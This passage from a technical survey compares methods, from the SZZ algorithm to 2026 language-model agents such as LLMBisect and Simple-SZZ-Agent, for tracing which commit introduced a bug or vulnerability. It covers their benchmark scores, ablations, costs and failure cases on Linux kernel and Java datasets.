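- **Critical lines.** The model picks the lines most closely related to the flaw, and the list contains only commits that changed them. If the fix deletes lines, the model looks among those first. For an addition-only fix, it looks for existing lines that use the same data as the new ones. If the fix only moves lines, it also considers the lines they moved past. This list is on average 81% shorter than the function history.
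- **Commit message.** A simple text search, without a model, extracts the names of functions, variables and data structures from the fix's message, along with the identifiers of any commits it mentions. The list contains earlier commits that match and that changed one of the same files as the fix.

The model then checks each commit in each list individually to judge whether it could have introduced the flaw, a step Zhang and colleagues call pre-filtering. Next, it compares the accepted commits within each list side by side and picks the most likely one. This leaves at most three commits, one per list. Finally, the model compares the remaining commits with each other. LLMBisect repeats this last comparison seven times and returns the commit that is picked most often. The lists stay separate until the end because the model makes more mistakes when it compares many commits at once.

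The n_gsm flaw went through these steps as follows:

| Step | Function history | Critical lines | Commit message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates on the list | 3 | 2 | 35 |
| Accepted one at a time | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Chosen by comparison | 1, wrong | 1, wrong | 1, correct |
| Votes in the final choice | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The model accepted 22 of the 40 candidates, only one of which was right. It still picked the right commit out of the 20 from the commit-message list. Its output for the final choice gave the reason that this commit had added the timer without a check for whether the connection was already dead.

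### What LLMBisect scored

Zhang and colleagues tested LLMBisect on 200 Linux CVEs, 100 from 2023 and 100 from 2024, using a September 2024 preview of o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. They removed the `Fixes:` tags from the commit messages because these tags name the introducing commit. LLMBisect found the introducing commit for 182 of the 200 flaws (91%), compared with 51% for V-SZZ and 33% for V0Finder. Its lists of affected kernel releases had an F1 of 0.965. On SymBisect's own test set of 32 bugs, LLMBisect identified the correct commit for 29, five more than SymBisect.

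Accuracy was 92% on the 2023 CVEs and 90% on the 2024 CVEs. The 2024 CVEs came out after the model's training data ended, so memorization probably explains little of the result. The choice of test cases may have raised accuracy more. Every fix in the test originally had a `Fixes:` tag, and developers who add the tag may also write more informative commit messages, a possible bias that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Accuracy fell to 71% when they removed all the commit messages, so the messages clearly matter.

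LLMBisect corrected most of V-SZZ's 98 errors:

| Why V-SZZ was wrong | Errors | LLMBisect was right |
|---|---|---|
| The introducing commit changed a deleted line but did not create it | 45 | 40 |
| The fix deletes no lines | 28 | 27 |
| The introducing commit changed other functions | 19 | 9 |
| The deleted lines had little to do with the flaw | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 98 | 81 |

Of the 102 cases V-SZZ answered correctly, LLMBisect got only one wrong. In the 40 corrected cases in the first row, V-SZZ's rule of choosing the oldest commit had picked one that was too early. LLMBisect can get these cases right because it uses a language model to analyze what each edit did.

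### Why comparison works better than a yes or no

Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of the design mattered by starting with a naive version and adding to it. The naive version goes through the function's history from newest commit to oldest and stops as soon as the model outputs "yes".

| Version | Candidate lists | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first yes | Function history | 30.5% |
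| Choose from as many recent commits as fit in one prompt | Function history | 58% |
| Check every commit, then compare those accepted | Function history | 77.5% |
| Same | Critical lines | 81.5% |
| Same, with a final choice | Function history and critical lines | 84% |
| Same, with a final choice | All three | 87% |
| Same, with seven votes on the final choice | All three | 91% |

The largest gain, from 30.5% to 77.5%, came from having the model review all the plausible commits before deciding. Both versions used the same function history, so the gain didn't depend on finding new candidates.

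The naive version did badly because the model says yes too often. Across the 200 flaws, the three lists contained more than 6,400 wrong candidates, and in pre-filtering the model accepted about a quarter of them. Suppose it has a one-in-four chance of accepting any wrong commit, independently of the others. If k wrong commits are newer than the right one, the chance of getting past them all is

P = (3/4)ᵏ

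This is 32% for four wrong commits and 6% for ten. Real errors are not independent, but the calculation shows how a moderate rate of false alarms can cause a search that stops at the first yes to fail. CommitShield's nine consecutive false alarms are an example.

The model rarely rejected a commit that had introduced a flaw. The lists contained the right commit for 190 of the 200 flaws, and pre-filtering kept all 190. A "no" was therefore very reliable, but a "yes" meant little more than that the commit was related to the flaw. Zhang and colleagues think the "yes" answers are unreliable because the model has no clear idea of what counts as introducing a bug, and in their conference slides they call models "eager to please". In a comparison, the model only has to pick the commit that best fits the explanation, without deciding whether each one is responsible for the flaw or merely related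 to it.

The model still compares commits best when the list is short. In the version that put many recent commits into one prompt, the prompt included the right commit for 149 flaws, and the model chose it for 116 of them (78%). In the full version, the right commit was among the final candidates for 186 flaws, and the model chose it for 182 (98%). This higher rate is partly due to agreement between the list from the function history and the list from the critical lines. Both lists included the right commit for 147 flaws, and the model chose it every time. When only one list included it, the model chose it for 35 of 39 flaws (90%).

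Voting helps because the model can give different answers to the same question. If it picks the right commit in 70% of runs, and the runs are independent, it will pick that commit in a majority of seven runs about 87% of the time. If it picks the right commit in only 40% of runs, that chance falls to 29%, so voting cannot correct a mistake the model makes consistently. In LLMBisect's test, the vote was unanimous in 76 of the 95 cases with three finalists and in 92 of the 96 with two. Voting raised the number of correct answers from 174 to 182.

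### The 18 failures

LLMBisect gave a wrong commit for 16 flaws and no answer for two.

| Where the right commit was lost | Failures |
|---|---|
| On none of the lists: it changed only files that the fix does not touch | 8 |
| On none of the lists: it changed the same file, but the message did not point to it | 2 |
| In the comparison within a list | 4 |
| In the final choice | 4 |

In more than half of the failures, the lists given to the model did not include the right commit, so a better model would have failed too. The eight cases in other files were missed because even the commit-message list includes only commits to files that the fix changes. Searching the whole kernel would have produced far too many candidates. Zhang and colleagues considered adding the functions that call the repaired ones, but this would not have solved any of the eight. They suggest following the program's data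 and control flow to other files, or using vaguer clues in the commit message, such as the name of a kernel module.

The four flaws that LLMBisect missed when comparing candidates within a list had an average of 84 plausible candidates, compared with 36.5 for all flaws. For three of the four, the model picked the right commit in some runs. Its answers also varied between runs for the flaws it missed at the final choice. Voting at the earlier step might correct a few of these misses, but it would cost more. LLMBisect used an average of 330,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) per flaw, which cost about $4.90 with o1, and one difficult case cost $41. LLM4SZZ used about 14,500 tokens per Linux fix.

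### How much depended on the model

Models varied widely in their ability to compare commits. LLMBisect's accuracy fell to 65.5% when GPT-4o replaced o1, and 49 of the 69 errors came from the two comparison steps. With a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, accuracy was 71%. Both figures are more than double the 30.5% for o1 when the search stopped at the first yes, so among these models the search procedure affected accuracy more than the choice of model.

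LLM4SZZ's performance depended much less on the choice of model. On Linux, its F1 was 0.569 with the smallest version of Llama 3 and 0.594 with the 70-billion-parameter version, and Risse and Böhme later found almost no improvement with models from 2025. This fits the failure analysis, in which more than half of the missed commits could not be reached from any line that the tool could trace.

The main results for Vercation, CommitShield, LLM4SZZ and LLMBisect come from models released in 2024 or earlier. Zhang and colleagues expect newer models to make LLMBisect more accurate. Risse and Böhme, and Lyu, Shi and colleagues (*AgentSZZ*, 2026), have since tested agents on tracing bugs of all kinds, not only vulnerabilities.

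## Agents that search the commit history, 2026

LLMBisect and LLM4SZZ prompt a language model with a fixed series of questions about commits that a conventional program has collected, and many of their failures occur because that program missed the right commit. An agent instead gets tools for searching and reading files, and chooses what to look at next after each result. Four teams published agents for this task between February and April 2026. The most detailed study is by Risse and Böhme, who presented it in October at ASE, a software engineering conference. Their test sets, like all the others in this section except that of MAS-SZZ, contain bugs of all kinds, not only vulnerabilities.

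### SZZ-Agent and its binary search

The first design, SZZ-Agent, keeps SZZ and adds a fallback:

1. SZZ traces the deleted lines. The agent receives the message and diff of the fix and of each candidate commit. It picks the earliest commit that introduced the bug, or answers that none did.
2. If the answer is none, or if SZZ found no candidates, the program collects every earlier commit to the files that the fix changed. It takes the commit in the middle of this history and gives the agent the complete files as they stood then, along with the versions just before and just after the fix. The agent judges whether the bug was already present. If it was, the search continues in the older half of the history, and otherwise in the newer half.
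3. When about 32 candidates remain, the agent reads their messages and diffs and picks one.

Halving reduces N candidate commits to 32 in about log₂(N/32) checks, so 1,000 commits need only five. But a single wrong check discards the half that contains the answer. If the agent were right 95% of the time, independently at each check, it would get all five right only 77% of the time. Halving also assumes that a bug stays in the code from its introduction until the fix, but the kernel flaw CVE-2017-18174 disappeared for six months and then came back.

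On 100 recent Linux fixes, choosing among SZZ's candidates gave an F1 of 0.48 at $0.18 per fix, and the binary search alone gave 0.76 at $1.20. Combining them gave 0.81 and cost $0.67 per fix, less than the binary search alone because the cheaper step settled many easy cases.

### Dropping both steps

Risse and Böhme then varied the point at which the halving stops and the agent chooses directly:

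| Candidates left when halving stops | F1 | Cost per fix |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.76 | $0.68 |
| 32 | 0.81 | $0.67 |
| 128 | 0.80 | $0.39 |
| 512 | 0.81 | $0.35 |
| No halving | 0.82 | $0.33 |

On 100 fixes, a difference of 0.01 is about one fix, so the scores from 32 upwards are practically equal. Surprisingly, the agent could choose from the whole history at once, at half the cost, without losing accuracy.

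They therefore removed the binary search and the SZZ step as well. The result, Simple-SZZ-Agent, puts the messages and diffs of all earlier commits to the changed files in a folder. The agent receives the message and diff of the fix and has to find the introducing commit with ordinary tools for reading and searching files. On the same 100 fixes it scored 0.82 at $0.38. The improvement was larger on three of the four older test sets:

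| Test set | Fixes | SZZ | LLM4SZZ | SZZ-Agent | Simple-SZZ-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 200 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| GitHub projects in C and C++ | 100 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| GitHub projects in Java | 75 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Apache projects in Java | 243 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Both agents ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Claude Opus 4.5. Risse and Böhme also tried Simple-SZZ-Agent with other models and with OpenHands, an open-source agent program, on the 100 recent Linux fixes:

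| Agent program | Model | F1 | Cost per fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.86 | $0.38 |
| OpenHands | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.83 | $0.63 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.82 | $0.38 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.80 | $0.25 |
| OpenHands | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 | $0.14 |
| OpenHands | MiniMax M2.5 | 0.79 | $0.04 |
| OpenHands | GLM-5 | 0.78 | $0.26 |
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.74 | $0.09 |

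Every combination did better than LLM4SZZ, which scored 0.62 on these fixes. OpenHands used roughly three to four times as many tokens as Claude Code with the same model, which may explain its higher scores. MiniMax is probably the most useful choice for someone tracing thousands of fixes, since it costs about a tenth as much as the best configuration and scores only seven points lower.

### Finding the commit with a short search string

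LLMBisect's model chose less accurately when one prompt contained many commits. Simple-SZZ-Agent often has hundreds of candidate commits, and sometimes thousands, but its F1 stayed above 0.80 for histories of up to 1,000 commits and fell to 0.72 for longer ones. Its cost hardly depended on the length of the history.

The logs show that this is because the agent never reads most of the candidates. It takes a short string from the fix, searches the folder for it, reads the commits that match, and tries another string if none of them fits. On average, it made 2.7 searches and opened files 9.8 times per fix. About 48% of the searches used text from the lines that the fix removed, and 44% used text from the fix's commit message. The search strings had a median length of 21 characters, and most were plain text rather than patterns with wildcards.

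One fix in a graphics driver replaces `fsleep()`, a waiting function that may put the running code to sleep, with `udelay()`, which waits without sleeping. The kernel had called `fsleep()` where sleeping is forbidden. The agent searched for "fsleep" and directly found the commit that had added the call. SZZ might have found this commit too, since the fix deletes the faulty line.

In the next example, the function `smc_ib_is_sg_need_sync()`, in the kernel's networking code, could crash because it used a pointer without checking that it was set. The fix adds three lines and deletes none, so SZZ has no deleted lines to trace and cannot find the commit that introduced the bug. The agent took the function's name from the fix's commit message, searched for it, and found the commit that had created the function. In *SZZBench*, Higo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) ran nine set-ups of line-tracing tools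 on artificial histories, and none returned any commit in the 14 histories whose fix only adds code.

In the photo viewer, a search for the copying function's name would return all four commits that touched the copying line, from March 2019 to January 2023. The agent would not need a rule for choosing the newest or the oldest, but it would still have to read the four diffs and work out that the flaw was there from the start.

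This search method works best when the fix and the introducing commit share words. Simple-SZZ-Agent's F1 was 0.89 on Linux and 0.76 on the Apache projects when both commits changed the same function, compared with 0.75 and 0.47 when they did not. Risse and Böhme accept that the agent may sometimes succeed just by matching a removed line, and they do not claim that it understands the bugs.

### Newer models and remembered answers

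SZZ-Agent used Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than the GPT-4o-mini that LLM4SZZ used, so SZZ-Agent's higher F1 might have come from the model rather than the method. Risse and Böhme therefore ran LLM4SZZ with newer models on the 200 Linux fixes. LLM4SZZ's F1 was 0.64 with GPT-4o-mini, 0.61 with GPT-5.2 and 0.65 with Opus 4.5. SZZ-Agent's F1 was 0.77 with Opus 4.5.

Two other teams also found that a newer model barely improves LLM4SZZ. In *AgenticSZZ*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced LLM4SZZ's DeepSeek model with its successor, and its overall F1 rose from 0.563 to 0.569. Lyu and colleagues, who built the agent AgentSZZ, replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5-mini, and LLM4SZZ's score on Linux rose from 0.588 to 0.593. The agents' lead therefore does not come from newer models alone.

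The other concern is that Opus 4.5 might have seen the original commit messages in training, since most of the test fixes, including the kernel's `Fixes:` tags, were public before its training data ended in August 2025. Risse and Böhme kept the agents from looking up the answers by removing the tags, hiding the identifiers of the right commits and blocking internet access, but the model could still have memorized them. To test for this, they collected the 100 recent Linux fixes, which date from September 2025 to January 2026. SZZ-Agent scored 0.81 on these and 0.77 on the older fixes, while Simple-SZZ-Agent scored 0.82 and 0.81, so memorized answers cannot explain the results.

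The fixes in this test are newer than the model's training cutoff, but many of the introducing commits are older, including the one that created `smc_ib_is_sg_need_sync()` in 2022. The model could not have learned in training that a later fix would be traced to that commit, but it may have learned the kernel's code and conventions well. The results therefore don't show how the agent would do on a project whose history was not in the training data, such as a company's private code. Risse and Böhme suggest that training a model further on such a project's history might help, but they did not test this.

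### The 13 failures in 100 cases

Risse and Böhme examined Simple-SZZ-Agent's errors on the recent Linux fixes by hand. They count 87 correct answers and 13 failures, which matches the results for OpenHands with Sonnet 4.5. (Claude Code with Opus 4.5, their default, got 83 right.)

| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| The right commit was not among the candidates | 4 |
| The agent confused a commit that changed the code with the one that created the bug | 3 |
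| The agent picked a commit within three places of the right one | 2 |
| The label is doubtful | 3 |
| Too complex for the researchers to explain | 1 |

The four missing commits changed none of the files that the fix changed. Simple-SZZ-Agent collects candidates only from those files, so no model could have found the commits among them. Across the four older test sets, this problem affects between 5.5% of cases (Linux) and 13.2% (Apache). In the three cases with doubtful labels, however, the agent's answer may have been right. Risse and Böhme, who are not kernel experts, do not decide whether it was.

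An agent's output rarely shows when it is wrong. Lyu and colleagues looked at 50 of AgentSZZ's errors on bugs from Linux, GitHub and Apache projects. In 35 of them the agent had chosen a related commit, usually one that was too recent, and in 40 of the 50 it had reported high confidence. Token use and cost are slightly better signs of error. Both were higher for wrong answers than for right ones in seven of the eight configurations that Risse and Böhme tried, though with Opus 4.5 in Claude Code the difference in cost was small ($0.46 for wrong answers and $0.38 for right ones).

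### AgenticSZZ: a ranked shortlist

Shi and colleagues published AgenticSZZ in February 2026, a month before the first version of Risse and Böhme's paper. They began by measuring where introducing commits are. For 2,102 fixes with 2,272 introducing commits, they compared the right answers with what git blame returns for the changed lines:

| Position of the introducing commit | Share |
|---|---|
| Among the commits that git blame returns | 57.2% |
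| Older than those commits | 10.3% |
| Between those commits and the fix | 17.7% |
| No lines to trace, because the fix only adds code | 14.1% |
| On a parallel branch | 0.7% |

Most of the commits in the second and third rows are close by in the history of the changed files. Of those older than the commits git blame returns, 80% are within 24 commits of them. Of those between the blamed commits and the fix, 80% are within 14 commits of the fix.

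AgenticSZZ builds its list of candidate commits by running git blame on the changed lines and up to two lines on either side, then adding up to 100 commits from the files' history in each direction, with a limit of 200 in total. It stores them in a graph that links each commit to the files and functions it changed and to the next commit in time. The agent sees the top 20 candidates, starting with those found by git blame, then older commits, then more recent ones. It can look up a commit's details, follow links to other commits that changed the same code, and read up to three diffs before it answers.

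Using the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2, AgenticSZZ scored 0.682 on 1,500 Linux fixes, 0.779 on the GitHub projects in C, 0.788 on the GitHub projects in Java and 0.468 on the Apache projects. Analyzing each fix cost about half a cent. AgenticSZZ beat LLM4SZZ on every set except Apache, where fixes tend to delete many lines that lead to many different commits. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its Linux score rose to 0.779.

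The temporal knowledge graph seems to have served mainly as a ranked shortlist, since the agent followed a link in only about one in five cases. Without the graph, the agent scored 0.560 on Linux, but that version also received only the commits' identifiers and messages, not their diffs. The comparison therefore does not show what a graph adds to an agent that can read the code. The longer list did help with commits that git blame does not return. For fixes that change or delete lines, AgenticSZZ found 125 of the 637 such commits in the test sets, while LLM4SZZ found 36 with the same model.

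AgenticSZZ's main advantage over a plain agent is its much lower cost, but it still needs a capable model. Shi and colleagues tested five models, and only the two largest beat a simple rule on all three test collections. The rule picks the most recent commit that git blame returns, and for fixes that only add lines, it traces the lines around the addition. The smaller models mostly accepted the order in which the commits were listed without checking it.

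### Searching the whole repository

AgentSZZ, from April 2026, gives the agent the project's full history but only five tools, each a restricted version of a Git command. The tools show a commit, run git blame, trace a function, search the history for a string, and search the code as it stood at a given commit. The instructions recommend starting with git blame and searching more widely if that fails.

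In one case the fix changed a driver for storage hardware. Git blame led to a commit that had only tidied up how the driver reports events. The agent then searched for the function that receives these events, found it in a shared library, and traced it to a commit that had rewritten the event handling four years earlier. That commit had introduced the vulnerability. The search took ten steps and ended in a file that the fix never touched.

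With GPT-5-mini, AgentSZZ scored 0.748 on the 1,500 Linux fixes at an average cost of $0.009 per fix. For Linux bugs introduced in other files, it found 43% of the introducing commits, while LLM4SZZ found 16%. When Lyu and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini an ordinary command line instead of the five tools, it usually kept running without reaching an answer. Its F1 was between 0.10 and 0.28 in their results table, but their text gives lower figures.

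This failure looks like a limit of the model or the set-up, because a newer model did very well under similar conditions. Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, gave Claude Code a repository, the fix and a short request to find the commit that introduced the bug. They used Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, and ran the earlier methods with the same model. The test covered 79 bugs in 70 Java projects:

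| Method, with Claude Sonnet 5 | F1 | Cost per fix |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with the whole repository | 0.771 | $0.17 |
| Simple-SZZ-Agent | 0.696 | $0.27 |
| AgentSZZ | 0.685 | $0.14 |
| SZZ-Agent | 0.635 | $0.45 |
| LLM4SZZ | 0.606 | $0.09 |

Kondo and colleagues wanted to include AgenticSZZ but dropped it after it hit their limits, including a cap of $5 per run, in two of the first three cases with this model.

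When left to choose its own commands, Claude Code rarely used git blame, the command SZZ depends on, which made up only 24 of the 1,808 Git commands it ran. In most runs it listed the history of the changed files, then opened the commits that looked relevant. The more restricted methods missed some bugs that Claude Code found because they never collected the right commit. This explains 11 of the 15 such misses by LLM4SZZ and 3 of the 6 by Simple-SZZ-Agent. In other cases, AgentSZZ and SZZ-Agent began with git blame, found a plausible commit and stopped.

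The scores are lower than one might expect from a newer model, partly because Kondo and colleagues removed more clues from the fix messages. Earlier tests had hidden only the identifiers of the right commits, which left other clues in 32 of the 79 messages, such as the name of the author who had caused the bug or a description of the change that introduced it. Risse and Böhme took their Java set from the same collection, so their score of 0.75 may be a little high.

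Wrong labels also lowered the scores. In 22 cases, Claude Code disagreed with the label at least once. On inspection, Claude Code was wrong in six, the label was wrong in seven, and the other nine were ambiguous. In four of the ambiguous cases, one commit had written code with a hidden fault and a later commit had made it fail. This is the same dispute over definitions as in the altered photo viewer. After correcting four labels and removing 12 cases, Kondo and colleagues report an F1 of 0.938 for Claude Code and 0.826 for Simple-SZZ-Agent.

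Claude Code's score of 0.938 is probably too high. Kondo and colleagues looked for wrong labels mainly where the labels differed from Claude Code's answers, so the corrections could hardly lower its score, and removing the ambiguous cases made the test easier. The earlier result of 0.771 against 0.696 is more reliable evidence that a capable agent does better without a prepared list.

### MAS-SZZ, tested on vulnerabilities

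Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-SZZ*, built their agents for security flaws and start from the CVE description as well as the fix. They divide the work among several agents:

1. One agent summarises the root cause and cites evidence for it from the description, the message or the diff. Another checks the summary and can send it back, for up to three rounds.
2. Further agents work out the purpose of each block of changes in the fix, discard the blocks that have nothing to do with the flaw, and choose the faulty line.
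3. A last agent follows that line back with git blame. At each commit it reads the message and the code and judges whether the flaw is present. It stops at the first version without the flaw and returns the commit that came next.

One example is CVE-2018-1322 in Apache Syncope, a program that manages user accounts. Some users could search and sort accounts by hidden fields, such as the answers to security questions, and so work out what the fields contained. The fix changes eight blocks of code in five files, but only one block matters. It adds the hidden fields to a list of fields that searches must not use. Two earlier commits had edited this list without adding them. V-SZZ stops at the older of these commits because it changed the line's text too much. MAS-SZZ continues to the commit that created the list, which is the one labelled as introducing the vulnerability.

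Cao and colleagues tested MAS-SZZ on most of the vulnerabilities that Bao and colleagues had labelled for V-SZZ, and on a newer Java set:

| Test set | Vulnerabilities | Best earlier method | Its F1 | F1 of MAS-SZZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-SZZ's set, C and C++ | 100 | V-SZZ | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| V-SZZ's set, Java | 69 | SZZ | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Newer Java set | 100 | LLM4SZZ | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The first two gains are small, and some of the improvement may come from the choice of model. Cao and colleagues compared eight models on these same vulnerabilities and used the one that did best on the C and C++ set, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. With GPT-4o-mini, the score on that set was 0.56.

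The judgment at each commit contributed most to MAS-SZZ's performance. Its F1 on the C and C++ set fell from 0.74 to 0.48 when it took the oldest commit to change the chosen line, and to 0.71 when it treated every block of the fix as relevant. Cao and colleagues did not test one agent working alone on the same flaws, so it is unclear whether dividing the work among several agents helps.

V-SZZ's dataset also makes it unusually hard for an agent to show an advantage, because it excludes fixes that only add lines and its labels favour V-SZZ's rule of choosing the oldest commit.

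## What diffs and commit messages reveal, and why the 2026 tests disagree

Most tracing tools that use a language model work from the fix's diff and commit message. Two teams measured how much each contributes by removing information from their own tools' input.

### Tests without the message or the diff

Risse and Böhme ran SZZ-Agent, their agent with a binary search, four times on the 100 recent Linux fixes:

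| What the agent received about the fix | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message and diff | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Message only | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Diff only | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Neither | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

With only the diff or only the commit message, the agent still beat LLM4SZZ, which had both and scored 0.62. With neither, it did worse than plain SZZ (0.56). It could compare the candidate commits with one another, but it had little information about which bug to look for.

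The message and the diff contain much of the same information. Compared with providing neither, adding the message raises F1 by 0.29 and adding the diff raises it by 0.25. If these gains simply added up, F1 would reach 1.02, above its maximum of 1. In the graphics-driver fix that replaced `fsleep()`, for example, the function's name appears in both places, so the agent could have searched for it given only one of them. Each also adds something, since the diff gives the exact text of the changed code and the message can name a function elsewhere or describe how the program fails.

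The test does not establish which of the two is more useful. On 100 fixes, a score near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.04, which is as large as the difference between the second and third rows.

LLMBisect depended more on commit messages. Without them, its accuracy on 200 kernel vulnerabilities fell from 91% to 71%. But Zhang and colleagues removed the messages of all commits, including the candidates the model had to compare, while Risse and Böhme withheld only the fixing commit's message.

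The loss affected three steps. The list of candidates that LLMBisect draws from the fix's message nearly disappeared, the model had less help choosing the critical lines, and it compared candidates without knowing what their developers intended. The missing list accounts for at most 15 of the 40 lost answers, because only 15 flaws had the right commit on that list and no other. The rest must come from poorer choices by the model.

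The model needed both the commit messages and the code to trace the n_gsm flaw, in which a timer could restart after the kernel had begun to shut a connection down. With both, it chose the right commit in all seven votes. With only the code, all seven votes went to a commit that had reorganised the function that the fix changes, and the same happened with only the messages. In one of these runs, the model described the right commit as adding a timer for sending data and found no connection with the crash.

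### VicDiff and the statements behind a flaw

Three other tools from 2026 ignore commit messages and use program analysis to extract more information from the diff. Guo and He present the first, VicDiff, in *Accurate Identification of the Vulnerability-Introducing Commit* (2026), which appeared at the same conference as LLMBisect.

Their main example is CVE-2023-6111, a Linux kernel flaw that could make the kernel free the same memory twice. Much of the fix only tidies the code, by moving two statements into a new function and changing some variable declarations. The repair is two added calls that remove an element from a list in time to prevent the second free. One statement that matters for the flaw appears in the diff only as unchanged context, so SZZ would never trace it.

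VicDiff works in four steps:

1. It discards changes that rarely matter: renamed functions, code moved into a new function, variable declarations, comments and blank lines.
2. It compares each remaining deleted statement with the added ones by position, operation and parameters. From this it decides whether the developer removed a statement, added one, or modified one in any of five ways.
3. It uses these classes to choose the critical statements in the vulnerable file. If the fix corrects a statement, VicDiff takes the old version of it. If the fix adds a check on a variable, VicDiff takes the nearest earlier statement that changes the variable and the nearest later one that uses it. If the fix moves a statement, VicDiff takes its neighbours.
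4. It goes back through the versions of the file and looks for the critical statements in the same order. When it reaches a version that lacks one of them, it stops and returns the commit that came next.

For CVE-2023-6111, VicDiff chose three statements and found the right commit. V-SZZ went one relevant commit too far back, and SZZ returned both commits.

The third step lets VicDiff handle addition-only fixes, which made up 1,636 of the 6,943 fixes that Guo and He collected. The fourth step is fragile because statements must match exactly, apart from spacing and comments. In CVE-2016-10044, a developer had replaced a number in a critical statement with a named constant. This didn't change the flaw, but the text no longer matched, so VicDiff stopped too early. The January 2023 edit to the photo viewer's copying line would stop it too early for the same reason.

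On the Linux kernel, VicDiff had a precision of 94.9% and a recall of 86.9%, against 64.3% and 83.2% for V-SZZ. These figures are not comparable with the other tools' scores, because Guo and He counted 880 file versions from 112 flaws. Suppose a flaw is present in 20 successive versions of a file, and a tool dates it one version too late. The tool has returned the wrong commit, but it has a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 1 because it labelled 19 of the 20 vulnerable versions correctly.

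Guo and He did not compare VicDiff with any tool that uses a language model. VicDiff handles only fixes to a single file and analyses only the code inside the changed functions. Within those limits it is fast, taking 0.89 seconds per flaw on a desktop computer.

### TraceVIC and the evolution of a line

TraceVIC, from September 2026, drops the assumption that the right commit is the newest or the oldest in a line's history. Tanish and colleagues trained a neural network to compare all of them:

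1. TraceVIC starts from the lines that the fix deletes. For an addition-only fix, it uses up to three existing lines instead: the nearest meaningful lines above and below the addition, and the first line of the function.
2. It lists every commit that changed each of these lines.
3. For each commit, it builds a graph of the code that the commit changed. The graph links statements by the order in which they run and by the data that passes between them. Further links connect the traced line in one revision to the same line in the next.
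4. The network ranks the traced lines, then ranks the commits in the histories of the best lines.

When a fix only adds lines, the choice of which existing lines to trace back from matters. The fix for CVE-2016-3135, another kernel flaw, adds a check for a number that grows too large for its variable. Tracing the line above the check, which calculates the number, leads to the introducing commit, but tracing the line below does not. In CVE-2014-2309, the third of five edits to a line introduced the vulnerability, and TraceVIC ranks that commit first.

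Tanish and colleagues tested the method on 755 kernel vulnerabilities, always scoring it on cases it had not trained on:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceVIC, first choice | 0.747 | 0.717 | 0.732 |
| TraceVIC, first two choices | 0.654 | 0.854 | 0.741 |
| TraceVIC, first three choices | 0.590 | 0.909 | 0.716 |
| AgenticSZZ with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.709 | 0.681 | 0.695 |
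| LLM4SZZ with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.676 | 0.705 | 0.690 |
| SZZ | 0.498 | 0.693 | 0.580 |

The first row is the fair comparison with AgenticSZZ and LLM4SZZ, because they give a single answer. TraceVIC leads by about four points there. Its performance depends heavily on having the whole history of a line. When the network could use only one revision, recall for its top three choices was 0.637. With all revisions it was 0.891, and adding the links between revisions raised it only to 0.909.

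The test left out many hard cases because Tanish and colleagues dropped 440 of the original 1,349 vulnerabilities, for which tracing produced no candidate commit. If each of these has one introducing commit and TraceVIC is counted as missing them all, its recall for the first choice falls from 0.717 to roughly 0.45. AgenticSZZ might have found some of the missing commits, since it also searches the wider history of the changed files, but it got no credit for this in the comparison.

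TraceVIC's best-known result is an F1 of 0.847 on 79 flaws from four projects it had not trained on: FFmpeg, ImageMagick, OpenSSL and PHP. It found at least one valid introducing commit for 78 of them. The score counts TraceVIC's first three choices for each flaw, and the 79 flaws have 135 valid introducing commits in total. A tool that gives one answer per flaw, such as LLM4SZZ, can find at most 79 of the 135, so even perfect answers would give it a recall of 0.585 and an F1 of 0.74, well below 0.847. LLM4SZZ scored 0.588 on this set. The flaws also come from V-SZZ's dataset, which includes only flaws whose fixes are small and delete at least one line.

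TraceVIC has a clearer advantage in speed. It ranked the commits for all 755 kernel flaws in 4.4 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 10.8 hours for AgenticSZZ and 28.7 hours for LLM4SZZ. The 4.4 minutes apparently exclude building the graphs, which TraceVIC stores and reuses.

### D-SZZ and the variable that a fix protects

D-SZZ, which Qi and colleagues presented in November 2026, builds on the observation that a security fix usually checks or corrects a value shortly before the program uses it. The dangerous statement is then the one that uses the value, even if the fix doesn't change it.

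To find the value, D-SZZ compares the fix with seven patterns that Qi and colleagues drew from 125 earlier fixes. A fix may correct a value, initialize a variable, change a variable's type, enlarge a memory buffer, change the locking of shared data, add or change a check, or change a function call. The pattern determines which variable D-SZZ follows. D-SZZ searches backwards from the changed statement to the nearest unchanged statement that mentions the variable. It then finds the same statement in the version before the fix and searches forwards to the next statement that mentions the variable. It treats that statement as vulnerable and traces it to its oldest version, as V-SZZ does.

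In one case from Vim, the fix adds a check that two variables are not empty and deletes nothing, so SZZ and V-SZZ have no line to trace. D-SZZ finds the later statement that uses the two variables and traces it to the introducing commit. It would also handle the altered photo viewer whose fix only adds a check on the title's length. There, the next statement that uses the title is the line that copies it, and the oldest version of that line dates from March 2019.

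Most of D-SZZ's accuracy comes from the patterns. When D-SZZ treated every change in the fix as relevant, its F1 on recent vulnerabilities from the NVD fell from 41% to 16%. When it kept the patterns but looked only at deleted lines, F1 was still 40%. Searching for the vulnerable statement helped more on Vim, raising F1 from 66% to 76%.

### The re-test on hand-labelled cases

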